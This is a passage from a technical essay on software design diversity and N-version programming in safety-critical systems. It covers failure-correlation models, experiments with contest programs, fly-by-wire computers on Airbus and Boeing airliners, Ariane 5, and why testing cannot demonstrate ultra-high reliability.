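| 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Someone who tested only single versions could not tell these cases apart.

### Independent work and independent failure

The second step of the derivation assumes that the teams are perfectly isolated, which is all the separation that advocates of N-version programming asked for. The failures in the model are still dependent. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, warn in a footnote against confusing "independent programming" with errors that appear independently.

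When one version fails on an input, that input is more likely to be a hard one, so a second version is more likely to fail on it too, even though the first failure does not cause the second. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version fails with probability 0.1 on those inputs and never on the rest. A version then fails on a random input with probability 0.001. If another version has already failed on that input, the input must be hard, and the probability rises to 0.1. In general, if θ is the probability that an independently built version fails on a given input, the probability that a second version fails, given that the first has failed, is E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ], where the mean and variance are taken over inputs.

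Eckhardt and Lee compare versions failing on the same inputs to tossing two coins under changing conditions. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under the other with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, so independence would give two tails in 25 per cent of throws. The real figure is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6², or 26 per cent, although neither coin influences the other.

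Avizienis complained that the 1986 papers did not document their rules for keeping programmers isolated from one another. Any sharing of information between programmers would have added to the overlap in failures, but stricter isolation could not have removed the overlap caused by the difficulty of particular inputs.

The formula gives the average over all pairs that a process might produce, and a particular pair can do better or worse. Two versions whose faults affect entirely different inputs never fail together, which is better than independence would predict. A process can produce such a pair even if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee answer that one pair is not enough to judge the process, just as two heads in two tosses are not enough to declare a coin biased.

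### What makes an input hard

Some inputs are hard because people overlook them, as several of Knight and Leveson's students overlooked the 180° case. Others are hard because of how the program combines its intermediate results. Bishop found this second cause while studying faults from the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection program. Some pairs of faults showed similar levels of dependence although they had little in common, an effect he traced to "error masking".

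Suppose that a pump must run if any one of several conditions holds, and that on 99 per cent of inputs at least one of them clearly does. A program that gets another condition wrong will still run the pump on those inputs, so its error can show only on the remaining 1 per cent. If two versions each get some condition wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of each other, each fails visibly with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and both fail visibly together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001. That is a hundred times the probability expected if their visible failures were independent. Unrelated mistakes can therefore produce correlated failures, because the structure of the task exposes them on the same inputs.

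Bishop notes that the anti-missile problem of 1986 contains many such "or" conditions. He says masking alone could make joint failures ten to a hundred times more frequent there than independence predicts, so the problem may have been close to a worst case for masking. But the inertial guidance program in NASA's study of twenty versions left little room for masking, and its versions still failed together. Near-identical faults caused most of these joint failures. Two dissimilar faults in the part that detects broken sensors also produced bursts of joint failures, because both tended to take effect when a sensor's status changed.

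### When the majority is wrong

Voting relies on most versions being right, so it makes failure more likely on an input where more than half of the population fails. If θ = 0.6, a single version fails with probability 0.6, but a majority of three fails with probability 3 × 0.36 − 2 × 0.216 = 0.648. With five versions the probability is 0.683, and it approaches 1 as the number of versions grows. A one-out-of-two system avoids this problem because it needs only one correct channel. On the same input, both channels fail with probability 0.36.

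Whether voting helps overall depends on the balance between such inputs and easier ones. Eckhardt and Lee proved that if θ never exceeds one half for any input that occurs, an N-version system is on average at least as reliable as a single version. The row for θ = 0.6 in the table shows that a low average failure rate does not guarantee this.

As the number of versions grows, the failure probability of the system approaches the share of inputs on which θ, the chance that a randomly chosen version fails, is above one half, plus half the share on which it is exactly one half. If such inputs exist, adding versions cannot bring the failure probability down to zero and may eventually raise it. In one example, the failure probability was lowest with seven versions and rose towards the limit as more were added, though the system remained better than a single version. In another, θ never exceeded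 0.1 and a single version failed with probability 0.0002. Five versions reduced failures about a hundredfold, but would have reduced them by a factor of more than a hundred thousand if versions failed independently. Reaching a failure probability below one in a billion took seventeen versions, whereas five would have been enough under independence.

Eckhardt and Lee invented these distributions because in January 1985 they had almost no data for estimating real ones. In the 1986 experiment, 8 of the 27 versions failed on the two worst of the million inputs, which suggests that θ was about 0.3 there. If that is typical, inputs that most programmers would get wrong are rare, which fits the finding that voting usually helped.

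A wrong specification is the extreme case. Suppose a valve should open at 90 degrees but is specified to open at 100. Every team that follows the specification will build a program that opens the valve too late, so θ = 1 for temperatures between 90 and 100. Since 1 squared is still 1, two or even twenty versions will fail on these inputs as often as one does. (Failure here means failing to do what the plant needs, since the versions do meet the specification.) If such temperatures make up five inputs in a million, the system will fail on at least five inputs in a million, however many versions it has.

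An unclear specification does less damage than a wrong one, because programmers may read it differently. PODS had experienced programmers and good quality control, and Bishop reports that all the faults found by comparing the finished programs came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Five of these faults affected only one of the three versions, and two affected two versions. In terms of the model, θ was between 0 and 1. Specification faults seem more likely than other faults to survive testing. In a German experiment with three versions of a reactor shutdown program, they made up 12 of the 104 faults found but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

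### Making the versions different on purpose

The Eckhardt–Lee model assumes that all teams draw from the same population. A project manager could instead require one team to use a different language, algorithm or testing method from the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to cover this approach, called forced diversity.

Let θ_A(x) be the probability that a version from process A fails on input x, and θ_B(x) the same for process B. With the input fixed, the two teams' results are again independent, so both versions fail with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x). Averaging over inputs gives

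P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance of the two difficulties replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, zero if the two difficulties are uncorrelated, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If A and B are the same process, the covariance equals the variance, and the formula becomes Eckhardt and Lee's. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two versions built by different processes can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

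Suppose that versions from process A fail with probability θ_A = 0.1 on 1 per cent of inputs and never on the rest, and that versions from process B fail with the same probability on a different 1 per cent and never elsewhere. Each version fails with probability 0.001 overall, as in the earlier example. Because no input is hard for both processes, a version from A and a version from B never fail together, and the covariance is −0.000001.

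The probability that both versions fail is sensitive to how much their hard inputs overlap. If a tenth of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the versions fail together with probability 0.00001, which is a tenth of the probability for two versions from the same process but ten times the probability under independence. The pair matches independence only when the overlap falls to one hundredth of A's hard inputs, the average overlap if the two hard regions were placed at random. To beat independence, the regions must overlap less than they would by chance, which is hard to achieve when two teams are solving the same problem.

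Individual faults are sometimes negatively dependent. Bishop compared how often pairs of faults in the PODS programs caused failures together with how often they would have done so if they were independent, and the results ranged from far more often to far less. The strongly negative cases occurred in functions that had to return 0 or 1. The fault in one program could only produce a wrong 1 and the fault in the other only a wrong 0, so the two programs could never both be wrong on the same input because of these faults.

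The evidence is thinner for whole populations. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between difficulties in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in data from an experiment on deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues later called the second case "rather a contrived one" and saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

A weaker result that is more useful in practice is that if two versions from process A would make as good a pair as two from process B, one version from each will be at least as good on average, and better if the difficulties θ_A and θ_B differ at all. This follows because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so E[θ_A θ_B] can't exceed the average of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²]. Littlewood and Miller found that the same principle holds for more channels when the system needs only one of them to work. With five channels and three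 equally good processes, two versions from A, two from B and one from C are a better choice than three from A and one each from B and C.

The condition that the processes are equally good matters. Take process A as before, with θ_A = 0.1 on 1 per cent of inputs. Process B is weakest on a different 1 per cent, where θ_B = 0.5, but it also has θ_B = 0.2 on the inputs where A is weak. An A version and a B version then fail together with probability 0.0002, twice the probability for two A versions.

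Under majority voting, forced diversity can make a system less reliable even when the development processes are equally good. In one example, three kinds of rare input each make up 0.1 per cent of the total. Versions from process A always fail on the first and second kinds, versions from B on the second and third, and versions from C on the first and third. Each version alone fails on 0.2 per cent of inputs. On each rare input, two of the three processes produce versions that fail, so a voter with one version from each process fails on 0.3 per cent of inputs, compared with 0.2 per cent for three versions from process A. If one correct version were enough, the mixed group would never fail. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mixture under majority voting without assuming conditions that nobody could check in practice.

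These formulas also apply outside software. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies the same reasoning to physical components, with operating environments in place of inputs. Components that are all more likely to fail in a harsh environment will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless different environments are harsh for different components.

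### Tens of thousands of contest programs

The 27 versions from 1986 were too few to show much about the shape of a difficulty function. Meine van der Meulen of City University in London found far more in the Online Judge, a website where people all over the world submit programs for set problems. The site checks each program automatically and usually returns "Correct" or "Wrong Answer". Miguel Revilla provided the collection, which held more than 2.5 million programs written for over 1,500 problems.

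One of these problems, "3n+1", involves sequences that start from a whole number. Each step halves the number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one, until the result is 1. The program receives two numbers and must find the longest such sequence for any starting number between them. The task is easy, but it is also easy to make mistakes, such as assuming that the first number is the smaller.

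*The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) analysed 36,123 programs for a single problem, then checked the findings on 89,402 programs for sixty problems. For most problems, van der Meulen's software ran each program on 2,500 or 10,000 inputs and recorded where it failed. From these records he could directly calculate the difficulty function, which is the share of programs that failed on each input, and how often a random pair would fail together as a one-out-of-two system.

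In his doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, van der Meulen (2008) reports that pairs of reliable programs failed on average about a hundred times less often than single programs, while unreliable programs failed almost independently. A hundredfold improvement is large, but if failures were independent, pairing programs that each fail on one in ten thousand inputs would give a ten-thousandfold improvement.

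It may seem odd that worse programs come closer to independence, but the Eckhardt–Lee model can produce this pattern. Suppose that careless slips give every input a difficulty of 0.001, and that one input in ten thousand also contains a trap that catches a tenth of all programmers. A single version fails with probability of about 0.001 and a pair with probability 0.000002, only twice the figure for independence. Now let testing remove all the slips and leave the trap:

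| | One version fails | Two fail together | Joint failures compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and trap | 0.00101 | 0.000002 | 2 times as many |
| Trap only | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 10,000 times as many |

Each version has become a hundred times more reliable, but the pair is only twice as reliable. Popov and Littlewood studied this kind of trade-off in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, where testing makes the versions more reliable but may also make them less diverse. The same effect could explain why, in the NASA study, voting helped least when the single versions were most reliable.

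The contest figures are averages over pools that include many correct programs, so they can show a large gain from pairing versions even when the faulty ones all fail on the same inputs. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the pools for three of the problems as a baseline for programs written by AI, and they note the high concentration of perfect programs. If 99 programs in 100 are perfect and the rest share one fault that makes them fail on a tenth of the inputs, a random pair fails on average a hundred times less often than a single random program. The gain comes entirely from the high chance that at least one of the pair is perfect. A buyer who happened to get two faulty programs would be no better off than with one.

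Van der Meulen and Revilla also tested forced diversity by pairing programs written in different languages, which helped only slightly. Van der Meulen reached the same conclusion about C, C++ and Pascal in his thesis. These languages resemble one another, so the comparison is a weak test of forced diversity in general. But Bishop had reached a similar view from earlier experiments, some of which included assembler, where the choice of language seemed to have little to do with how many faults the versions shared. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B are nearly the same, because most of the difficulty lies in the problem, which a new language doesn't change. Different algorithms or sensors might make the two functions differ more, but language is one of the easiest differences for a manager to prescribe.

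Contest programs are also a poor model of safety software. The disadvantages Van der Meulen lists for his approach include small programs, a lack of experimental control, self-selected participants, and an abnormal debugging process. However, the collection offers a large number of programs and a way to check whether the pattern holds across many different problems.

### Fewer coincident failures from a better process

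Michael Lyu, one of Avizienis's former students, continued to test the claim that a disciplined process would reduce shared failures. In 1993 he published an experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell on a flight-control program. Bishop reports that, of twelve versions, seven had no known faults after a first acceptance test, and majority voting among three versions failed about 13 times less often than a single version. After a second, more severe test, only one faulty version was left. Any group of three would have outvoted it, but with one faulty version there was no way to tell whether failures overlap.

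Almeida and colleagues cite a later experiment, by Cai, Lyu and others, as evidence for N-version programming. In their summary, the experiment showed that better training, stable specifications and cleaner development protocols can drastically reduce coincident failures.

This is consistent with the Eckhardt–Lee model, in which difficulty depends on the development process. Training programmers to expect a trap lowers θ on the inputs that contain it, and lowering θ where it is high reduces joint failures most, because θ is squared in the formula. The result supports the advocates' claim that careful development is worthwhile, but it does not show that the versions failed independently. In the example with slips and a trap, testing halved coincident failures while the departure from independence grew from a factor of 2 to a factor of 10,000. Judging independence requires comparing joint failures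 with the failure rates of the individual versions, as Knight and Leveson did in 1986.

### Measuring difficulty before the versions exist

To use either model at the start of a project, an engineer has to know the difficulty function θ, and there is no practical way to find it. Estimating θ for even one input takes a large number of separately written programs. With 27 versions, an input of difficulty 0.03 has a 44 per cent chance of causing no failures, and would then appear to have a difficulty of zero. A real project has only two or three versions, and none of them exist at the start, when the engineer needs the estimate.

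One way to reduce the problem is to assume a general shape for the distribution of difficulty. *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software* (Nicola and Goyal, 1990) proposed the beta-binomial distribution, which treats difficulty as following a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 that are each described by two numbers. An analyst then has to estimate only those two numbers instead of a separate θ for every input. But the estimate still requires a sample of finished versions, either for the new problem or for an old one assumed to resemble it.

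Under the Eckhardt–Lee model, versions from a single process cannot, on average, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The model therefore cannot explain every result after the event, although some difficulty function will fit almost any pattern of overlap. It also removes an argument that engineers had been using. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that nobody can infer from two versions with failure probabilities of 0.001 each that the pair has a failure probability of 0.000001, even if the teams were perfectly separate, and that the dependence has to be measured.

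The general advice from the models is to choose methods that are about equally good but weak on different kinds of input. Littlewood and colleagues admit that this is hard to follow. Engineers seldom know their methods' weaknesses, and even when they know which mistakes a method encourages, they don't know how often those mistakes will cause failures in use. The choices also interact. Two languages and two testing methods allow four ways of building a version, and a manager who knows how much the languages differ and how much the testing methods differ still can't tell which two of the four will fail together least.

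## Diverse programs in aircraft, spacecraft and networks

Engineers were already putting diverse programs into airliners when Eckhardt and Lee published their model in 1985. Aircraft makers had begun to replace the cables between cockpit and wings with computers that send electrical commands, known as fly-by-wire. They started with surfaces that a pilot can manage without. According to The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995), Boeing decided in 1978 to let computers move the 757 and 767's slats, flaps and spoilers, which are wing panels that change lift and drag. It kept mechanical linkages for the primary controls.

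Airbus took a similar step with the A310 in the early 1980s. In *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris explain that the computers on such aircraft must almost never move a control surface wrongly, because that could destroy the aircraft. But they are allowed to stop working, because that only gives the crew more to do. Switching off is therefore a safe state for the system.

The A310's slat and flap control uses this safe state. As Knight and Leveson describe it, two programs run on different microprocessors, each at its own pace, and the system continuously compares their outputs. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, the system disconnects after a fixed delay and the crew follow backup procedures. The comparison detects any design fault that makes the outputs diverge, but not a mistake that makes both programs command the same wrong position.

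### The A320: different programs for different dangers

The A320, certified in early 1988, controls all its surfaces electrically, so its flight controls can't simply switch off. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) describes how the aircraft's designers at Aerospatiale dealt with this.

Each of the five flight-control computers has two channels with separate processors, memories and power supplies. The control channel commands the surfaces. The monitor channel, which runs a different program, calculates where the surfaces should be and checks the result. If the two differ by more than a threshold for long enough, the computer cuts its connection to the actuators (the devices that move the surfaces), and the computer next in priority takes over. One working computer is enough to fly the aircraft safely.

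Five computers of one design could all shut down for the same reason, so Airbus used two designs. Thomson-CSF built the two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) around the 68010 microprocessor. SFENA and Aerospatiale built the three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs) around the 80186. The two types have different functional specifications, and each type needs a control program and a monitor program, so the system uses four programs instead of one.

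The control and monitor programs differ to stop a faulty program from driving a surface the wrong way, and ELAC and SEC differ to stop all the computers from shutting down together. The designers therefore did not have to choose between majority voting and a safe state. Although the aircraft cannot safely shut down in flight, an individual computer can, as long as a computer of another kind is ready to take over.

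The threshold for disagreement has to be wide enough to allow for inaccurate sensors and channels that do not run in step, or healthy computers would disconnect. It also has to be tight enough for the aircraft to tolerate any error below it, so the engineers assess how such errors would affect handling and structural loads. Bishop points out that this compromise is easier in continuous control than in many other applications. Most control programs correct themselves because they keep receiving data on how the aircraft has responded, so small differences between versions don't build up.

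The two types of computer also do different work. Traverse and colleagues write that the secondary computers in the wider Airbus family have simpler functions and lack features such as flight envelope protection, which keeps the pilot from stalling or overstressing the aircraft. This gives some defence against a wrong specification, because a mistaken requirement for stall protection cannot cause a failure in a computer that doesn't have it.

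Teams have had to cooperate to keep their designs different. As the number of electronics suppliers fell, teams choosing their parts separately became more likely to pick some of the same ones. Airbus therefore had the teams for the primary and secondary computers agree to choose different components. Avizienis had wanted teams to work without contact, but here that would have made the designs more alike.

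Airbus used diversity to supplement checking, not to reduce it. Briere and colleagues state as their basic rule that "the software is made in the best possible way", with dissimilarity as an extra precaution. The A320 programs had to meet the strictest civil standard of the time. This differs from the 1984 suggestion that running unverified versions together might cut costs and raise reliability.

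### The 777: three processors and one program

Boeing made a different choice for the 777, which entered service in 1995. Yeh (1998), in *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*, describes triple redundancy of all hardware, including computers, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths, as central to the design. According to *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023), a review from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the aircraft has three identical primary flight computers, each with three separate processing units, called lanes. One lane uses an Intel 80486, one a Motorola 68040 and one an AMD 29050. All nine lanes run software written in the programming language Ada, but each type of processor needs its own compiler to translate Ada into machine instructions.

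The system takes the median of the three computers' outputs. If they command 2.1, 2.2 and 9.0 degrees, the surface moves to 2.2. Taking the median doesn't require two outputs to match exactly, so it avoids the false alarms that rounding causes in a strict vote. The lanes within each computer also monitor one another, so a design fault in one type of processor or its compiler should upset only one lane in each computer, but a mistake in a shared Ada program would affect all nine.

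Boeing had planned more diversity than this. In *Boeing 777*, a post to an online discussion group, Pilgrim (2002), an engineer at the company that made the computers, recalls that the original languages were C, Ada and PL/M. Gillon (2002), a colleague who worked on the project from before its launch until the aircraft entered service, adds in another post, *naval systems*, that two of the three prototype teams did not use Ada. He writes that Boeing moved to a single design with common code very late, because of decisions by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that he does not specify.

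Gillon's personal recollections conflict with Ashmore and colleagues, who write that different teams developed the software for each lane. Gillon was there, so his account probably deserves more weight on this point. The disagreement matters less because Ashmore and colleagues also conclude that most of the difference between the lanes came from the hardware and compilers.

Boeing's published reason concerns the teams' independence. In an article that Ashmore and colleagues cite, Yeh described Boeing's experience with the 7J7, an earlier airliner project whose work led to the 777's flight controls. The separate teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that their independence was "irreparably compromised". An answer given to every team leads them all to read the specification the same way, including any mistake in that reading, while an answer given to only one team may make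 the versions disagree even though each follows its instructions.

Bishop reports an average of 150 questions per team in NASA's study of twenty versions, but only 11 per team in the later experiment by Iowa and Rockwell. A better specification might therefore have reduced Boeing's problem, though a specification for a whole airliner's controls is much harder to perfect than one for an experiment.

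Another explanation is available only third-hand. According to a magazine article that Ward (1996) recalled in *Ada / Boeing 777*, Boeing stopped the C and PL/M projects after 18 months and moved their staff to testing on the Ada project, because experts needed to work together. Ward did not believe this reason. If the account is right, Boeing gave up two extra versions and gained more testers for the remaining one.

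### The Space Shuttle and Ariane 5

The Space Shuttle carried five general-purpose computers of the same type and used two separately written programs on them. In *Shuttle Primary Computer System*, an interview with IBM's Shuttle software staff, Tony Macina explains that the primary software occupied at most four of the computers at a time. The fifth held the Backup Flight System, which Rockwell wrote in case the primary software contained a design fault. The backup could fly the ascent and the return to Earth.

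If a design fault had caused the Shuttle's four primary computers to make the same error, they would have outvoted the backup four to one in an automatic majority vote. The crew therefore had to decide when to switch to the backup. No crew ever did so during a mission, so the backup was never tested in a real emergency.

Ariane 5, a European rocket, had no such alternative on its first flight in June 1996. Its two inertial reference systems, which measured the rocket's motion, ran in parallel with identical hardware and software. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the active unit detected a numeric overflow, meaning a number too large for the space reserved for it, and shut down as its designers had intended. The backup unit had just shut down for the same reason, and without either unit the rocket was lost.

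The designers of Ariane 5 had prepared for a random hardware fault. A separately written second program might have saved the rocket if it had reserved more space for the number or continued with a capped value, but it might also have failed. The engineers had reused software from Ariane 4, where the number stayed small enough to fit. A second team working from the same assumptions about the flight could also have reserved too little space, and if a common specification had required a shutdown after any overflow, both units would have shut down.

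A cheaper defence, data diversity, would probably not have helped Ariane 5. It gives identical programs slightly different inputs, for example from sensors in different places. This can work when a fault affects only a small patch of inputs, like the ones Ammann and Knight mapped, because one copy may receive a value just outside the patch. But Ashmore and colleagues warn that two healthy sensors measuring the same situation seldom give very different readings. On Ariane 5, both units measured the same flight, and every value above the limit caused an overflow.

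A similar failure occurred on the ground at NATS, which runs Britain's air traffic control. NATS kept a second flight server in case the first failed. When an action triggered a hidden fault, the first server shut down by design, and so did the second, which ran the same software. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers.

### Credit for dissimilar versions in certification

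Aviation authorities require engineers to show that any combination of failures with catastrophic consequences is "extremely improbable", which they translate into a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. Briere and colleagues explain that, for the Airbus systems, engineers calculate probabilities only for physical faults and assess design faults qualitatively. The calculation therefore includes no figure for how often two different programs would fail together.

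DO-178C, the main guidance for software in civil aircraft, takes a similar approach. In the summary by Ashmore and colleagues, it lists dissimilar versions among the possible architectures but attaches two warnings:

- Any work finished before the versions separate, such as writing a common set of requirements, can introduce the same error into all of them.
- Nobody can usually measure how different the versions are, or how much protection the difference gives.

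Developers therefore usually treat dissimilarity as protection on top of the other activities in DO-178C. Airbus did the same on the A320, although it was certified under an earlier edition of the standard.

Traverse and colleagues write that the rules do not clearly require a design to tolerate its own design faults, except when an applicant wants to reduce its "development assurance effort", the work of showing that it has developed the system rigorously enough. An applicant can thus cite a system's dissimilar parts to argue for doing less of this work. Airbus used both a rigorous process and dissimilar computers.

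Other standards do not supply the missing measurement. Ashmore and colleagues quote a United States military handbook that limits the probability of a common-mode failure in flight controls to one in a billion, unless the buyer chooses another figure. Engineers are to verify that the limit is met through hazard analysis and fault trees, which trace how combinations of faults lead to an accident. But the handbook gives no detailed advice on protecting against such failures in software. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, warns that no algorithm for combining protective techniques will be correct for every application.

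### Versions chosen by their users

Ethereum, a public blockchain, uses separately written programs on a much larger scale. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Working from common specifications, several teams have written their own programs, called clients, to maintain Ethereum's ledger. The voters are validators, who lock up a deposit in Ethereum's currency and vote on each new block of transactions. A block becomes final when validators with at least two thirds of the total deposits have voted for it.

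The damage from a fault in one client therefore depends on how many validators use it. The following table assumes that the fault affects every validator using that client and that all the others work correctly:

| Share of deposits behind the faulty client | If its validators stop voting | If its validators accept an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one third | The others continue to finalise blocks | The others finalise the correct chain |
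| Between one third and two thirds | Finalisation stops for a time | Neither side can finalise at first |
| More than two thirds | Finalisation stops for a time | The invalid block can become final |

An aircraft's designer decides which program each computer runs, but Ethereum's operators choose their own clients. If operators with most of the vote choose the same client, the network behaves much like a triple in which two of the three versions are copies, even if five or ten clients are available.

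### What years of service can show

Traverse and colleagues report two flights on which having two types of computer helped. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and the temperature rose until both ELACs stopped working, because a component in one batch did not tolerate the full specified temperature range. The SECs took over. On an A340, an unusual failure of a single component disabled all three primary computers until a reset restored them. Both events support Airbus's decision to use different hardware, but in neither did one program compensate for a fault in another.

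In June 2020, the three primary flight-control computers on a China Airlines A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei. Ashmore and colleagues class this as a software common-mode failure. Although the Airbus arrangement includes secondary computers of another design, the aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew stopped it with manual braking about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been used for more than 8.7 million flight cycles without any other known failure of this kind.

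Failures can also escape notice. Ashmore and colleagues describe a type of military aircraft that already had dozens in service when engineers installed extra recording equipment for a weapons test. The recordings showed that all the aircraft's computers had failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. The aircraft had coasted while they restarted, and the pilot had noticed nothing. Without the weapons test, these flights would have counted as evidence that the software worked.

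The official target for catastrophic failures of the flight controls is one in a billion hours, and even a perfect record would be too short to confirm it. The Airbus fly-by-wire family had flown more than 40 million hours when Traverse and colleagues wrote. Flying that long without such a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below one in about 13 million hours.

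It would be even harder to determine how much diversity contributes to a good record. Nobody has flown A320s with the same program in every channel for comparison. The 777 is a poor substitute because it differs from the Airbus aircraft in its hardware, control laws, development process and much else. If both types fly safely, separately written programs may have been unnecessary, or they may have prevented failures that other measures prevented on the 777. Ashmore and colleagues conclude that design diversity "cannot be relied upon" against common software failures, and note that neither manufacturer made a specific claim about how well it works. The absence of such claims is a good reason not to count on a particular benefit, but it is not evidence that the benefit is small.

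An experiment can measure the contribution directly by recording what happens each time a version fails. Ashmore and colleagues cite one that Anderson and others published in 1985. Professional programmers built a naval command and control system of about 8,000 lines with recovery blocks, in which a second program takes over if the first one's result fails a test. The recovery blocks dealt adequately with 165 of 222 potential failures, or 74 per cent, but they required more code, more memory and longer running times. This is only about a fourfold reduction in failures, though it would be useful for ordinary software.

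## What reliability can be claimed for diverse versions, and what a proof adds

Anderson and his colleagues could measure the benefit of recovery blocks because their naval system produced 222 potential failures. An authority that licenses an airliner or a reactor has to decide before service begins, when a good system has shown few failures or none. Diversity may well make such a system more reliable, but it is harder to show by how much before people depend on it.

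In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) find ample evidence that diversity improves reliability on average, but very little evidence of how large the average improvement is. They consider it very difficult to estimate the reliability of one particular system.

### Why testing cannot reach the target

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued in 1991 that testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software, whether it consists of one version or several. They gave a fuller account in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

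The required failure probability is about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ (one in ten million to one in a billion) for a flight of one to ten hours. Software does not wear out, but its failures look random from outside because its inputs arrive unpredictably. A flight-control program handles about ten inputs a second, so to meet a target of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, it must fail on fewer than three in a million billion.

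The direct way to check this is to run the program and wait for it to fail. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, one copy would have to run for about 114,000 years without failing to give even 63 per cent confidence that the program meets the target, and for about 340,000 years to give 95 per cent. Running many copies at once shortens the test, but not enough. For a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli calculate that a test able to tell a good system from one ten times worse would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

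Testing faster than real time helps only if inputs are rare in service. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day could reach the same target in about 1.3 years of testing. With ten inputs a second, it would take more than a million years.

Another way to save time is to use a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the failure rates measured after each repair during debugging and predicts the rate after the latest one. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But the last fault repaired would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

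The reliability that can be claimed for several versions depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose that three versions run once a second and that each fails on one run in a million, a rate that testers can demonstrate in about five weeks. If the versions fail independently, the probability that a majority fails is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without assuming independence, the same measurements allow any probability from zero to about 1 per cent per hour.

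Somebody therefore has to measure how often the versions fail together. A majority vote among three versions fails whenever two of them fail on the same input, so these joint failures must be at least as rare as the failures allowed for the whole system. Measuring how often they occur takes as long as testing the whole system.

A shorter test can be badly misleading. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and that joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures. Anyone who took this as evidence of independence would claim a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times better than the truth. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can refute independence for versions that fail together often enough to observe, but no feasible experiment can confirm it for versions reliable enough for flight.

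A general model that predicted joint failures from easily measured quantities would avoid the problem. But checking the model would require testing systems as reliable as the target, each for more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli left open the possibility of finding a formula for system failure whose terms can all be estimated with moderate amounts of testing.

Their argument applies equally to a single program, so it does not show that diversity is ineffective. They also concede that experiments cannot settle whether fault tolerance or formal verification works better at this level of reliability.

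In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence, including good engineering practice. They found that each kind of evidence supports claims only up to some limit. Combining several kinds supports stronger claims, but these still fall short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude.

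Some readers took this as a defence of certification without numbers, since nobody could demonstrate 10⁻⁹ anyway. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected that reading. They argued that if the evidence justifies only limited confidence, the people who decide whether to accept the risk should know that. They also denied later writers' frequent claim that they had set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford.

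### Testing a protection system

A protection system is easier to test than a flight controller, because it has to act only in rare emergencies. Engineers state its reliability as a probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when it has to act. Testers simulate demands at random, in the proportions they expect in service, and check each response.

Suppose the owner wants to claim a pfd of no more than 0.0001. If the true value were exactly 0.0001, the system would pass n tests in a row with probability 0.9999ⁿ. Testers can make the claim with 99 per cent confidence once this probability has fallen to 0.01, which gives

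n = ln 0.01 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 46,000.

At one simulated demand a minute, the test takes about a month. Demonstrating a pfd of 10⁻⁸ would take about 460 million demands, or about 875 years at the same rate.

If the owner assumes that the two channels fail independently, they could claim a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁸ for the pair after testing each channel on 46,000 demands without a failure. Without that assumption, 46,000 successful demands on the pair show only that its pfd is below 10⁻⁴, which the tests had already shown for each channel.

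These test counts apply only if no test fails. If one does, the strict course is to repair the fault and start the count again. A program whose pfd is exactly the claimed 0.0001 has only a 1 per cent chance of passing all 46,000 tests. For a 90 per cent chance, its pfd must be more than forty times lower.

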